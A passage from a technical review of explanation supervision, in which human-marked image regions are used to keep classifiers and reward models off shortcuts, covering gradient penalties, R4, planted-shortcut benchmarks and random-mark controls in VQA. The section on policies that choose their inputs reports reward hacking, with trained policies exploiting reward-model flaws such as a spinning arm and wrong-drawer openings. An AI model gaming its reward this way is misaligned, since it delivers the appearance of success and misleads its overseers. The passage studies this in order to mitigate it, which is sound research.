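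The constraint must also carry over from annotated images to new ones. If the marks on different images were unrelated, satisfying them on one set would be no evidence that a model would satisfy them on another. In synthetic experiments with two-layer networks, models trained with a plain penalty satisfied the constraint less closely on new data than models trained by a method that alternates between imposing the constraint and fitting the labels.

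A preference pair has a binary label, so the general theorem should extend to how accurately a reward model ranks new pairs from the same source. The theorem does not cover the behaviour of a policy trained on the reward model's scores.

In *From Attribution to Action*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) analyse how changing the background affects a classifier's loss. They assume that the object determines the label in the same way before and after the change. Under that assumption, if the classifier's predicted probabilities change by at most ε, its average loss changes by at most a constant times ε. They also prove that a mark can be too tight, because a model limited to part of the object can't achieve a lower error on ordinary data than one that uses all of it, and does worse if the missing part carries extra information. In the pushing task, a box around only the arm would not show whether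 the object moved.

This analysis starts with a model that already ignores the background, which Hong and colleagues express as a gradient near zero with respect to the background. A linear model has the same gradient at every image, so checking one image is enough. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that even the largest component of the gradient at one point is informative about a linear model. But a deep network can have a zero background gradient at every training image and still use the background.

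### Flat at every training image

To vary the steepness of the step in the earlier example, code a grey background as x₂ = −1 and a blue one as x₂ = 1, and let the background contribute

$$s(x_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-kx_2}}$$

The number k sets how steep the step is. The gradient is the same at both colours.

| Steepness k | Gradient at grey and at blue | Change in score from grey to blue |
|---|---|---|
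| 2 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.033 | 0.987 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 0.9999 |
| 20 | 0.00000004 | 1.0000 |

As the step gets steeper, the score depends more on the background and the penalty gets smaller. Training can thus reduce the penalty and fit the preferences better while the model still relies on the shortcut. A ReLU network can make the penalty exactly zero with the function ReLU(x₂ + ½) − ReLU(x₂ − ½), which is flat at both colours and rises by one between them.

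*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses a similar example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 2, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a smooth example in which the output changes by 0.993 but the local gradient is 0.034. A penalty applied at both ends would still catch these two curves, because each is steep at its start, but it would miss a step that is flat at both ends.

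Sundararajan and colleagues propose integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image to the actual image and multiply it by the difference between the two. The attributions add up to the whole change in output, so the step would receive its full unit. They report that this takes 20 to 300 gradient computations per image, which is a lot of computation if training has to repeat it at every update.

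### Smoothing the model or changing the input

In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) argue that gradient penalties work only when something else keeps the model smooth. They study a Gaussian process, a statistical method that averages over possible curves and gives more weight to smooth ones. The input has one relevant feature and one shortcut, and they fix the gradient for the shortcut at zero at every training point.

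They prove that changing the shortcut by δ still moves the output by at least an amount proportional to δα/β, where α/β controls how quickly the curves can bend. (This β is unrelated to the weight decay above.) The guarantee therefore improves only as α/β shrinks. Shrinking α/β smooths the model in every direction, so it also limits what the model can learn from the relevant feature.

The proof does not cover neural networks, but Heo and colleagues show the same pattern in a small network. With a gradient penalty and no weight decay, the boundary between two classes ran in the right direction at each training point but curved in between, and strong weight decay straightened it.

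Their alternative is a form of mask-based augmentation that looks for the most damaging change outside the mark:

$$L = \ell(f(x),y) + \gamma \max_{|\epsilon_i|\le\kappa}\ \ell\big(f(x+(1-m)\odot\epsilon),\,y\big)$$

where ℓ is the ordinary label loss, κ limits the change to each pixel and γ is a weight. In the step example, a change of up to two units turns grey into blue while the label stays the same, so the model can no longer use the colour to fit the label.

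For this kind of training, they prove an upper limit on how far the output can move. The limit is proportional to C, the greatest distance along the shortcut from any possible input to the nearest input the model already handles well. If training covers every background, C is zero and the model needs no extra smoothing.

Covering every possible background is hard when an image has many pixels. Heo and colleagues work out a case with D irrelevant features that each equal the label exactly, and one relevant feature that equals the label plus noise of variance 1/K. Training on randomly altered copies gives the irrelevant features a combined weight of D/(D + K). With K = 10, their weight is 9% if there is one irrelevant feature and 99% if there are 1,000. Searching for the worst change works better than adding random noise, but the search also gets harder with more pixels.

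They therefore combined the worst-case search with a gradient penalty. The table shows accuracy on the class or subgroup where the model does worst (the worst group), averaged over three runs.

| Training | Decoy-MNIST | Plant | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Worst-case changes | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Both | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

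Decoy-MNIST pairs each handwritten digit with a coloured area that reveals the label in training. Plant contains images of healthy and diseased leaves, and the test replaces their backgrounds with a constant value. ISIC contains images of skin lesions, with coloured patches beside about half of the harmless ones. The combination helped most on Decoy-MNIST, where half of every image was irrelevant. Heo and colleagues chose the settings for those models using images in which the colour no longer matched the digit. Engineers without such images would find it harder to choose good settings.

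### Penalising the largest gradient nearby

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla keep the gradient penalty but apply it to a neighbourhood of each training image:

$$L_{\text{mark}} = \max_{\|\xi\|\le\epsilon}\big\|(1-m)\odot\nabla f\big(x+(1-m)\odot\xi\big)\big\|$$

The method is called R4, for "robustly right for the right reasons". For the step with k = 10, the gradient at the grey background is 0.00045, and the largest gradient within half a unit is still only 0.066. A neighbourhood of one unit reaches the middle of the step, where the gradient is 2.5. The penalty therefore works only if ε, the radius of the neighbourhood, is large enough to reach the place where the score changes.

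By the mean value theorem, if the gradient outside the mark never exceeds δ in the neighbourhood, the output can change by at most δε there. Ghitu and colleagues give a looser limit, δε(1 + ε/2), and their proof assumes that a small gradient also keeps the second derivative small. That assumption is false in general, because a function with small, rapid ripples can have a small gradient and a large second derivative, but the mean value theorem argument doesn't need it.

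They also argue that R4 should beat the combined method of Heo and colleagues, which limits output changes but limits the gradient only at the training image. For a linear model with k irrelevant features, they derive an upper limit on the irrelevant weights that is √k/ε times larger for worst-case output training than for R4. With 10,000 irrelevant features and ε = 0.1, the factor is 1,000.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because a looser upper limit does not prove that the weights are larger. It also cannot show that searching the neighbourhood helps, because a linear model has the same gradient everywhere, which makes R4 equivalent to penalising the gradient at the training image.

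Finding the true maximum is impractical for a deep network, so Ghitu and colleagues tested three approximations. One samples random changes, another follows gradients to search for a bad change, and a third computes a guaranteed upper limit. Their formulas for all three measure how much the gradient changes within the neighbourhood. As written, these would be zero for a linear model that relies entirely on the background, so the gradient at the image itself would also need a penalty.

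They used six datasets, three with planted shortcuts. In one, each positive film review in the training set began with "spielberg" and each negative one with "jonah". The table shows worst-group accuracy on five of the six. A dash means they did not report that combination.

| Dataset | Labels only | Gradient penalty | Method of Heo and colleagues, combined | R4, gradient search | R4, guaranteed limit |
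|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 22.4% | 85.4% | 88.1% | 89.5% | 94.7% |
| Decoy DERM (skin images) | 48.4% | 68.3% | 70.1% | 70.5% | 78.1% |
| Decoy IMDB (film reviews) | 0.1% | 64.7% | – | 83.0% | – |
| ISIC | 51.7% | 63.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 71.5% |
| Plant | 52.5% | 64.8% | 76.0% | 79.2% | 82.3% |

The sixth dataset, Salient ImageNet, contains photographs with relevant and irrelevant regions marked. The score for relying on relevant regions was 51.6 with the gradient penalty and 68.5 with R4's gradient search. The gradient penalty did far better on Decoy MNIST in these tests than in those by Heo and colleagues, probably because the shortcut here is in a small corner patch instead of half the image.

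Ghitu and colleagues report that R4 consistently cuts test errors by 20% compared with the best earlier methods. On the four datasets where both methods ran, the average accuracies imply that the best version of R4 for each dataset makes 24% to 57% fewer errors than the combined method of Heo and colleagues. On ISIC, it makes only 8% fewer errors than a gradient penalty averaged over noisy copies of the image. Results on the plant images varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 20.6 points for the plain gradient penalty.

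Ghitu and colleagues suggest that weight decay, rather than the marks, may account for much of the robustness reported in earlier work. When they removed marks from the training data but kept each method's tuned weight decay, the accuracy of the methods that used weight decay hardly changed. On Decoy MNIST, the version of R4 with the guaranteed limit used no weight decay, and its accuracy collapsed only when no marks were left.

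They also damaged the marks on purpose. Enlarging the penalised area until it covered relevant pixels did the most harm, while shrinking it had little effect. This suggests that when a rater outlines the reason for a preference, an outline slightly too wide is safer than one too tight.

### When a policy chooses the inputs

All of these guarantees depend on the model's inputs resembling the annotated images. A classifier may receive other inputs by accident, but training a policy on a reward model steers it towards whatever scores highest, even if that is unlike the annotated images.

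In the two-feature example, the penalty left a background weight of 0.016. This is harmless while backgrounds differ by one unit, but a policy that can shift the background feature by 101 units gains as much reward as it would by improving its pushing by one unit. The spinning arm in the Reacher experiments exploited a small wrong weight on speed in the same way. A nonlinear model can be exploited even if its background weight is zero near the annotated images. For example, if the score steps up at x₂ = 3 and R4 searches only within one unit of −1 and 1, the penalty stays near zero until a policy reaches the step.

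*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists pessimism among the possible responses, which means subtracting an uncertainty estimate from the reward so that the policy gains less from poorly tested outputs. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) constructs a case where the best-fitting reward leads to the wrong action often enough that the expected loss exceeds 0.1, while the error of a pessimistic version vanishes. Pessimism addresses a different weakness from marks, because a shortcut that held in every training pair may leave the model confident, so an uncertainty estimate need not flag it.

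Another option is to apply the constraint to the policy's own runs. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a visual reward model called Robometer, in a task where a robot had to open the middle drawer. Training a policy on Robometer's scores raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of success raised the success rate by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by 1.6 points.

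Robometer looked reliable before training because it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But it scored a random success above a wrong-drawer run only 54% of the time. Most failures made little progress and scored low, so training replaced them with both successes and wrong-drawer runs.

Luo and colleagues then redrew each run's frames so that every object not named in the instruction stayed in its starting position, and had Robometer score the redrawn frames. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. On a physical robot, the policies trained on the original scores opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of 120 trials, compared with 10.8% for those trained on scores from the redrawn frames and 8.3% for the initial policy. The method used no human marks and did not retrain the reward model. It removed the irrelevant movement from every run the policy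 produced, which a penalty on a fixed set of annotated clips cannot do.

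## Experiments with planted shortcuts

A real dataset can contain several shortcuts, and researchers seldom know them all, so it is hard to tell why a model does better after training with marks. Many researchers therefore plant a shortcut themselves. They add a cue that matches the label in the training images but not in the test images. Because they know the cue, they can train a second model on images without it to see how much accuracy the marks could restore. They can also run the model on the cue alone to measure how much it relies on the cue.

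Hwang and colleagues used blue and grey backgrounds as a planted shortcut in a reward model. The experiments below all used classifiers instead. They tested whether marking image regions can stop a model from using a shortcut, but they did not involve preference pairs or a policy trained on the model's scores.

### Grey squares and coloured digits

Ross and colleagues built Decoy-MNIST, the best-known test of this kind, from MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They put a 4 × 4 pixel grey square in a random corner of each image. In the training images, the square's shade was 255 − 25y for the digit y, so a 0 came with a white square and a 9 with a nearly black one. In the test images, the shade was random.

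On ordinary MNIST, their network classified 96% of test images correctly. With the decoys, it reached 99.6% on the training images but only 55% on the test images. Penalising the gradient on the decoy squares restored test accuracy to its level on ordinary MNIST.

In a smaller experiment, Ross and colleagues made 5 × 5 pixel images in which two rules each separated the classes perfectly: whether the four corners had the same colour, and whether the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. The network consistently learned the corner rule. When they penalised the gradient at the corners, it switched to the top-row rule, and over a wide range of weaker penalties it used a mixture of both. The switch required about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough if every training batch included some of them.

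Decoy-MNIST was easy enough to solve without human-marked regions. Ross and colleagues trained one model, then trained a second with a penalty on its input gradient wherever the first model's had been largest. One round restored the ordinary accuracy, because a network that can't use the decoy square has little but the digit to use. A person still has to decide which of the two models is right for the right reasons.

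Rieger and colleagues repeated the test with a convolutional network and averaged thirty runs. Ordinary training reached 60.1% accuracy, their CDEP penalty 97.2% and the gradient penalty 99.0%. They also built ColorMNIST, in which each digit has its own colour in training and the test images have inverted colours. On ColorMNIST, ordinary training and the gradient penalty both scored 0.2%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, and CDEP reached 31.0%.

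Marking the digit's location doesn't help on ColorMNIST because the colour is on the digit. Rieger and colleagues instead penalised the contribution of single pixels, which have a colour but no shape. Their method therefore relied on their knowledge that colour was the shortcut.

Marking the Decoy-MNIST images also required knowing the shortcut, since the marks covered the grey squares themselves. A rater explaining a preference would outline the digit, so the penalty would have to cover everything else in the image.

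### Six methods on the same images

Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, compared six methods on Decoy-MNIST and on DecoyFMNIST, which adds the same squares to small grey pictures of clothing. Four of the methods penalise attribution on the square and differ in how they compute it:

- the input gradient, as in Ross and colleagues;
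- Grad-CAM, a coarser map computed from a convolutional layer;
- influence functions, which estimate how training examples affect a prediction;
- contextual decomposition, as in CDEP.

A version of HINT, Selvaraju and colleagues' method, instead trains the model to bring its Grad-CAM map closer to a mask of the digit or garment. The counterexample method, a form of mask-based augmentation, adds copies of the training images with the square's pixels randomised.

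The comparison included a control with random marks, each a small rectangle at the middle of the image's top or bottom edge, away from both the object and the decoy. The table shows test accuracy with correct marks and how much random marks changed accuracy compared with ordinary training. All figures are averages over five runs.

| Training | Decoy-MNIST | DecoyFMNIST | Effect of arbitrary marks (points) |
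|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.9% | 58.3% | – |
| Ordinary, on images without decoys | 98.8% | 89.1% | – |
| Gradient penalty | 98.8% | 89.4% | +3.3 / +1.4 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4% | 78.6% | −4.2 / +7.9 |
| Influence-function penalty | 99.1% | 87.6% | −22.1 / −37.3 |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 76.7% | +17.8 / +12.2 |
| HINT | 96.6% | 58.2% | +4.1 / −3.2 |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% | +0.3 / −1.2 |

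CDEP gained 18.2 points on Decoy-MNIST with correct marks and 17.8 with meaningless ones, so almost none of its gain came from the information in the marks. The 97.2% that Rieger and colleagues report may not reflect that information either, since they ran no control with meaningless marks on that dataset. The gradient penalty and the counterexamples both gained about 20 points with correct marks and very little with meaningless ones, so most of their gain did come from the information in the marks.

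HINT is the only method in the table whose marks show the reason for the label, as a rater's marks would, instead of the shortcut. It gained nothing on the clothing images. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that rewarding attribution on the garment is not enough to stop a model from also using the square. The result is fragile, though, because HINT gained 21 points on the same images when the marks covered only half of the correct region.

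Incomplete marks hurt the counterexamples more than the gradient penalty. When the mark covered only the top half of each square, the gradient penalty kept nearly all of its gain on Decoy-MNIST and 24.2 of 31.1 points on DecoyFMNIST. The counterexamples kept 6.7 of 20.0 points on Decoy-MNIST and 3.4 of 29.4 on DecoyFMNIST, because half a grey square still reveals the shade. Methods that hide or alter part of an image therefore need a mark that covers the whole shortcut.

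The number of marks mattered less. The gradient penalty needed only a few dozen, although counterexamples needed considerably more. Ghitu and colleagues found that marks on 20% of the training images could be enough for their R4 method. Friedrich and colleagues trained models without marks for 50 passes through the data, then added the marks. All the methods except CDEP and the influence-function penalty could still correct the model, which suggests that marks might also help when a shortcut is discovered in a reward model after training.

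### Correcting one map but not another

*One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting, 2023) examined whether supervising one kind of attribution map also corrects the others. In explanatory interactive learning (XIL), people correct a model's explanations. The paper's "wrong reason" score is the percentage of decoy pixels whose attribution exceeds a threshold. The table gives this score on Decoy-MNIST for four kinds of map. Lower is better in every row except the last.

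| Map used for scoring | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty | Grad-CAM penalty | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 23.1 | 0.0 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 38.7 | 13.3 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 41.3 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 2.2 |
| LIME | 59.8 | 32.1 | 33.3 | 29.6 |
| Test accuracy | 78.9% | 98.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |

LIME hides random parts of an image and fits a simple model to the changes in output. After training with the gradient penalty, the input gradient no longer highlights any of the decoy, but LIME still highlights about a third of it. Using both penalties lowers most of the scores without raising accuracy.

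The remaining LIME score doesn't prove that the model still depends on the decoy. The model's accuracy equals that of a model trained without decoys, and the score counts any pixel above the threshold, however little it affects the answer. LIME also gives each image segment a single value, so a segment that includes part of the digit could raise the score for the corner. The safer conclusion is that a perfect score on the map used in training is weak evidence about other maps, and that a behavioural test is needed to determine what the model uses.

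Results on the ISIC skin images were harder to interpret. Friedrich and colleagues tested on images without the coloured patches. The Grad-CAM penalty cut the wrong-reason score, measured on Grad-CAM maps, from 35.2 to 0.9, while accuracy stayed at 88.4%. No other method improved accuracy either. The maps also showed another possible shortcut, the dark corners of some images, which nobody had marked.

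Rieger and colleagues did find a small gain on ISIC images without patches. CDEP raised the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cancers and false alarms, from 0.56 to 0.61. Excluding images with patches from training gave 0.59.

### Clothing on photographs

Dembinsky and colleagues designed a harder planted-shortcut test and measured the model's behaviour separately from how the maps looked. They cut out clothing items from Fashion-MNIST, resized and rotated them, and pasted them at random positions on photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. The model has to name the item. The mark is the item's exact outline, so it covers what determines the label and doesn't indicate the shortcut.

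They planted three kinds of shortcut:

- **Patch:** a coloured square in the upper-left corner.
- **Background:** the type of photograph, such as one particular CIFAR-10 class behind most of the shoes.
- **Colour cast:** a tint over the whole image, including the clothing.

In training, the cue matched the item's class with probability p, set to 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95. One test set kept the same p, and a shifted test set used p = 0.1, which is chance level for ten classes. At p = 0.95, a model that used only the cue would score 95% on the first test set and 10% on the shifted one.

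The team trained two image models on 20,000 images each. ResNet18, a convolutional network, was trained from scratch, while ViT-B/16, a transformer, had already been trained on a large collection of photographs. The team compared Sufficiency and Uncertainty, which alter the training images, with two attribution penalties. Invariance penalises attribution outside the outline, and Alignment matches the whole attribution map to the outline. They also tested all four together, a combination that Ying and colleagues call VisFIS.

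Sufficiency raised accuracy on the shifted test set by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. The attribution penalties raised it by at most 1.6 points, although they increased the share of attribution inside the clothing by up to 14 points. Uncertainty rarely helped. The marks made little difference when the shortcut was absent or weak. Gains were clearest at high values of p, where ordinarily trained models relied most on the cue. The transformer showed the same pattern but had less room for improvement.

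Several of the models that improved on the shifted test set did the same or worse on the test set that kept the shortcut. This is expected, because a model loses useful information when it ignores a cue that is right 95% of the time. A team that tests a reward model only on held-out preferences from the same source could therefore reject the better model.

### Measuring what the model uses

To measure reliance directly, Dembinsky and colleagues ran each model on two kinds of altered image. One kept the clothing and replaced everything else with the average colour of the dataset. The other kept only the shortcut, and always the one that matched the correct class. The foreground preference is the difference in accuracy:

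$$\Phi = A_{\text{object only}} - A_{\text{shortcut only}}$$

If a model correctly names 40% of items from the clothing alone and 90% from the patch alone, Φ is −50 points. If training changed these figures to 70% and 30%, Φ would rise to +40. But Φ would also rise, to −30, if the figures fell to 30% and 60%, even though the model had become worse at recognising clothing. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore report both accuracies. Uncertainty sometimes raised Φ in this misleading way, by lowering both accuracies.

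After ordinary training, ResNet18 did better on the patch alone than on the clothing alone at every strength, including p = 0.5. With backgrounds and colour casts, the shortcut outweighed the clothing mainly at high strengths. Sufficiency shifted the model towards the clothing most reliably, especially for patches and strongly correlated backgrounds. The attribution penalties had smaller and less consistent effects.

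Sufficiency has an advantage in this test because it trains on the same kind of image that the test uses, clothing against a plain background. Some of its gain may come from that training. But that can't explain its higher accuracy on the shifted test set, where the items appear on photographs, so Φ isn't the only evidence of a real change in behaviour.

The same check could work for a reward model. A team would have it rank pairs with only the marked regions visible, then again with only the backgrounds visible.

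### Why colour casts resist masking

Hiding everything outside the outline removes a corner patch or a background photograph, but not a tint that also covers the clothing. At p = 0.95, the tint left in the masked image still predicts the right class 95% of the time, so Sufficiency can reward a model for using the tint.

Attribution penalties have a similar gap because they penalise the model for using the tint in the background but not for using the same tint on the clothing. In the experiments, Sufficiency gave weaker and less consistent gains on colour casts than on patches. Invariance and Alignment were more competitive on colour casts, though their gains were small.

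Randomly recolouring the clothing during training would break the link, but someone would first have to know that colour was the problem. A reward model for generated pictures could have the same weakness if the pictures raters preferred also tended to have a warm tint.

### Why the combined objective does not add up

Ying and colleagues got their best results on shifted data by combining all four objectives. In Dembinsky and colleagues' tests, the combination helped in some patch settings but often lost the gains that Sufficiency achieved alone. It also caused comparatively large losses on the test set that kept the shortcut.

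Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the objectives interfere with one another. They chose the best weight for each objective separately, then used all four weights together without another search, which may have made the interference worse. If each weight were 0.5, the extra terms would have a total weight of 2, compared with 1 for the ordinary label loss. The terms also overlap. Once Sufficiency has reduced reliance on a patch, a penalty on the patch has less to correct but still constrains the model. Dembinsky and colleagues acknowledge that a joint search might have found a better combination.

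### Better behaviour, less faithful maps

The team also tested the faithfulness of six kinds of attribution map by erasing pixels. They erased the most important pixels first, according to the map, and then repeated the test with the least important first. If the map is faithful, the model's answer should change early in the first test and late in the second. The score is

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(L_i - M_i), \qquad w_i = \Big(1 - \frac{i-1}{n}\Big)^{3}$$

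where Mᵢ is 1 if the answer is still the same after i steps of erasing the most important pixels, and 0 otherwise. Lᵢ is the same for the least important pixels. For maps that score individual pixels, each step erases 5% of the image, so there are 20 steps. The weight wᵢ shrinks with each step, so the eleventh step counts an eighth as much as the first.

Improvements in model behaviour often came with lower faithfulness scores. With backgrounds at p = 0.95, Sufficiency improved ResNet18's accuracy on the shifted test set and its foreground preference, but lowered faithfulness for all six kinds of map. With patches at p = 0.95, the combined objective improved accuracy, foreground preference and the share of attribution on the clothing, but also lowered faithfulness.

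Dembinsky and colleagues' explanation is that training shifted the maps towards the clothing more than it changed the model's behaviour. Before the correction, a map could score highly by highlighting the patch the model was using.

The formula may also give higher scores to models that depend on a small cue. If a model uses only a patch covering less than 5% of the image, and its map ranks that patch first, erasing the patch changes the answer at the first step and the score is about 5.5. A corrected model might use evidence from the whole garment, with a map that ranks those pixels perfectly. If its answer changes only at the fifth step, it scores about 2.3, although its map is just as accurate. A drop in this score is therefore weak evidence against a training method whose behavioural results have improved.

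### How far the results carry

Gradient penalties did much better on Decoy-MNIST than the attribution penalties did here, perhaps partly because the penalties take different forms. Dembinsky and colleagues rescale each map before penalising it, so a model can lower the penalty without becoming less sensitive to the background. The penalty used by Ross and colleagues is unscaled and can't be lowered this way.

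The penalty may also have been too weak. The Invariance term was sometimes up to a hundred times smaller than the label loss, well short of the balance Ross and colleagues recommend. Dembinsky and colleagues report that small weights already changed the maps and that larger ones added little. A weak penalty is therefore a less likely explanation for the map results, but it could still explain the models' behaviour.

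Network depth is another possibility, since ResNet18 is much deeper than the networks in the early Decoy-MNIST tests. In *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, Zhang, Williams and Toni (2023) warn that shortcuts may re-emerge in deep convolutional networks with earlier mark-based methods. They penalise the network's internal activations instead.

Dembinsky and colleagues used only one attribution method during training, the plain input gradient, so their results don't rule out better penalties. Their images are also synthetic, with one known shortcut and a pixel-perfect outline of every item. The exact outlines probably favour Sufficiency, since incomplete marks badly damaged the counterexamples of Friedrich and colleagues.

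The choice of λ is a more serious problem for the accuracy figures. For each objective and shortcut, the team tried five values and reported the result with the highest accuracy on the shifted test set. This favours marked training over the baseline, which had only one setting. If random variation in each result had a standard deviation of about one point, the best of five runs of a useless method would beat the baseline by about 1.2 points on average. The gain of at most 1.6 points from attribution penalties could therefore be partly luck, but the 4.8-point gain from Sufficiency is harder to explain this way.

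In practice, engineers may not have a shifted test set for choosing λ. They could instead use the validation images whose cue doesn't match the item, which would be about 250 of the 5,000 at p = 0.95, but they would need to know what the shortcut was to find them.

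## Visual question answering and the random-mark control

Two years before Friedrich and colleagues trained on meaningless marks, the same control had undercut some of the best-known results for explanation supervision in visual question answering (VQA). A VQA model receives a photograph and a question about it, and must give a short answer. The dispute ran from 2019 to 2024 and involved models far weaker than today's, none of them reward models. The design of the experiments still matters because it doesn't depend on the model under test.

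### Answering without looking

VQA models usually choose from a list of a thousand or more possible answers, and for many kinds of question a few answers are much more common than the rest. For example, Wu and Mooney (2019) note in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* that about 40% of questions beginning "what sport" have the answer "tennis". A model can therefore score well by learning which answer usually follows which opening words, while barely using the picture.

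This shortcut is in the wording of the question, whereas the grey squares and blue backgrounds in the earlier experiments were in the image. Marks on the image can't cover it and can only help indirectly, by making the model rely more on the image and so less on the wording.

Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) built a shifted test set for this shortcut, VQA-CP (for "changing priors"), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*. They grouped questions that shared both their opening words and their answer, such as every "What color is the…" question with the answer "white". They then put each whole group into either the training set or the test set. In the first version, the most frequent sport is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test, while the photographs are of the same kind in both.

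A model that reads only the question scored 43.0% on the ordinary version of the data and 16.0% on VQA-CP. The winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge, which also uses the picture, fell from 59.7% to 36.3%.

### Collecting human attention maps

Most of these studies use heatmaps from *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (Das, Agrawal and colleagues, 2016) as their marks. About 800 online workers saw blurred photographs, each paired with a question, and rubbed them with the mouse to sharpen the parts that mattered for answering the question.

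Das and colleagues tried three versions of the task, then asked a second group of people to answer the questions from the partly sharpened pictures. The second group got 75.2% right when the first workers had not known the answer, 78.7% when they had known it, and 71.2% when they had also seen the sharp original. Accuracy with fully sharp pictures was 80.0%. The team therefore showed workers the answer but not the original, and collected maps for 58,475 training questions.

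A map made this way shows which image regions would let someone else reach a known answer. That is close to, but not the same as, a person's reason for a judgement, because a rater who marks regions in a preferred clip has just made the judgement themselves.

The human maps are fairly consistent. Different people's maps for the same question had an average rank correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.26 between human maps and the best model's attention. The human maps also tend to highlight the middle of the picture. A map that highlights the centre, whatever the question, has a correlation of 0.46 with them.

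### Two methods and their gains

HINT, the ranking loss of Selvaraju and colleagues, was the first big success with these maps. The base model, UpDn, represents each picture as a set of detected objects. Fine-tuning it with HINT raised its accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.5% to 46.7%, using maps for about 6% of the data. With maps for 1.5%, the gain was about 5 points.

The rank correlation between the model's attribution maps and the human ones also rose from −0.09 to 0.18. Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that HINT makes a model "right for the right reasons". They did not train a comparison model on wrong marks.

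Wu and Mooney noticed that a model can rely on the right object and still give the wrong answer. Asked what a man is eating, their base model based its answer on the banana in the picture but answered "hot dog", which was commoner in training. Their method, Self-Critical Reasoning (SCR), first finds the marked object v* that most affects the correct answer and strengthens its influence. It then adds a penalty for each wrong answer a that the model ranks above the correct one, up to five of them:

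$$L_{\text{crit}} = \sum_a w(a)\,\big(S(a, v^*) - S(a_{\text{correct}}, v^*)\big)$$

S is the gradient of an answer's probability with respect to the object, so the penalty is large when the banana supports "hot dog" more than it supports "banana". The weight w(a) is small for near-synonyms such as "cow" and "cattle".

SCR raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.7% to 49.2% with the maps from Das and colleagues, and to 49.5% with objects taken from people's written explanations. But Wu and Mooney also ran a version without human explanations, marking the objects named in the question or its answer, and it reached 48.5%. These objects included only about half of those highlighted in the human maps, so most of the gain did not require a person to mark the image.

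### The same gain from random marks

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested whether the marks had to be correct. They trained HINT and SCR on the real marks, on inverted marks (1 minus each object's human importance score) and on random marks, which gave each object a score drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They also tried fine-tuning with an extra loss that uses no marks. All figures are averages over five runs.

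| Training | VQA-CP test | Yes/no questions | "Other" questions | VQA-CP training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40.1% | 41.1% | 47.2% | 84.0% |
| HINT, human marks | 48.2% | 65.2% | 47.5% | 73.9% |
| HINT, inverted marks | 48.0% | 67.2% | 47.1% | 71.2% |
| HINT, random marks | 48.1% | 66.9% | 46.9% | 72.0% |
| SCR, marks from written explanations | 49.1% | 70.3% | 48.0% | 75.9% |
| SCR, random marks | 49.1% | 74.7% | 45.1% | 70.0% |
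| Extra loss, no marks | 48.9% | 69.8% | 47.8% | 78.0% |

"Other" questions are those whose answer is neither yes, no nor a number. HINT gained 8.1 points with human marks and 8.0 with random ones. Drawing new random marks on every pass through the data worked just as well, so the model didn't need the wrong regions to stay the same from one pass to the next. The versions of HINT trained on human and random marks were both right or both wrong on about 91% of test questions, compared with 84% for the human-mark version and the base model.

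The human marks did have some effect on what the model used. HINT's maps had a correlation of 0.10 with the human ones when it trained on human marks, compared with 0.05 for random marks and 0.01 for the base model. Shrestha and colleagues also counted a correct answer as properly grounded if the object that most affected it was among the three that people had ranked highest. Human marks gave the best result of any version on this measure, but only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's were properly grounded. The small improvement in the maps had no visible effect on accuracy.

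SCR's "other" questions are a partial exception, because real marks beat random ones there by 2.9 points, a difference that does not show in the overall figures. But most of that gap arises because random marks made the model worse. Real marks improved on the base model by only 0.8 points, and the loss without marks did nearly as well.

### Why a worse fit scores higher

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularisation, meaning anything in training that keeps a model from fitting the training data too closely. Every version that did better on the test set did worse on the training set. On the ordinary VQA data, where the same answers are common in training and testing, HINT lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. A model that had learned to use the right parts of the picture should have improved on this data too.

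A model can score higher on VQA-CP by fitting the training data poorly, because the answer frequencies are roughly reversed between training and test. Among yes/no questions, "no" is more common in training and "yes" is more common in the test. Suppose "no" is right for 70% of these questions in training and 30% in the test. A model that always answers "no" scores 30% on the test, and one that guesses at random scores 50%. The second model scores 20 points higher because it lacks the bias toward "no", even though it has learned nothing about the images.

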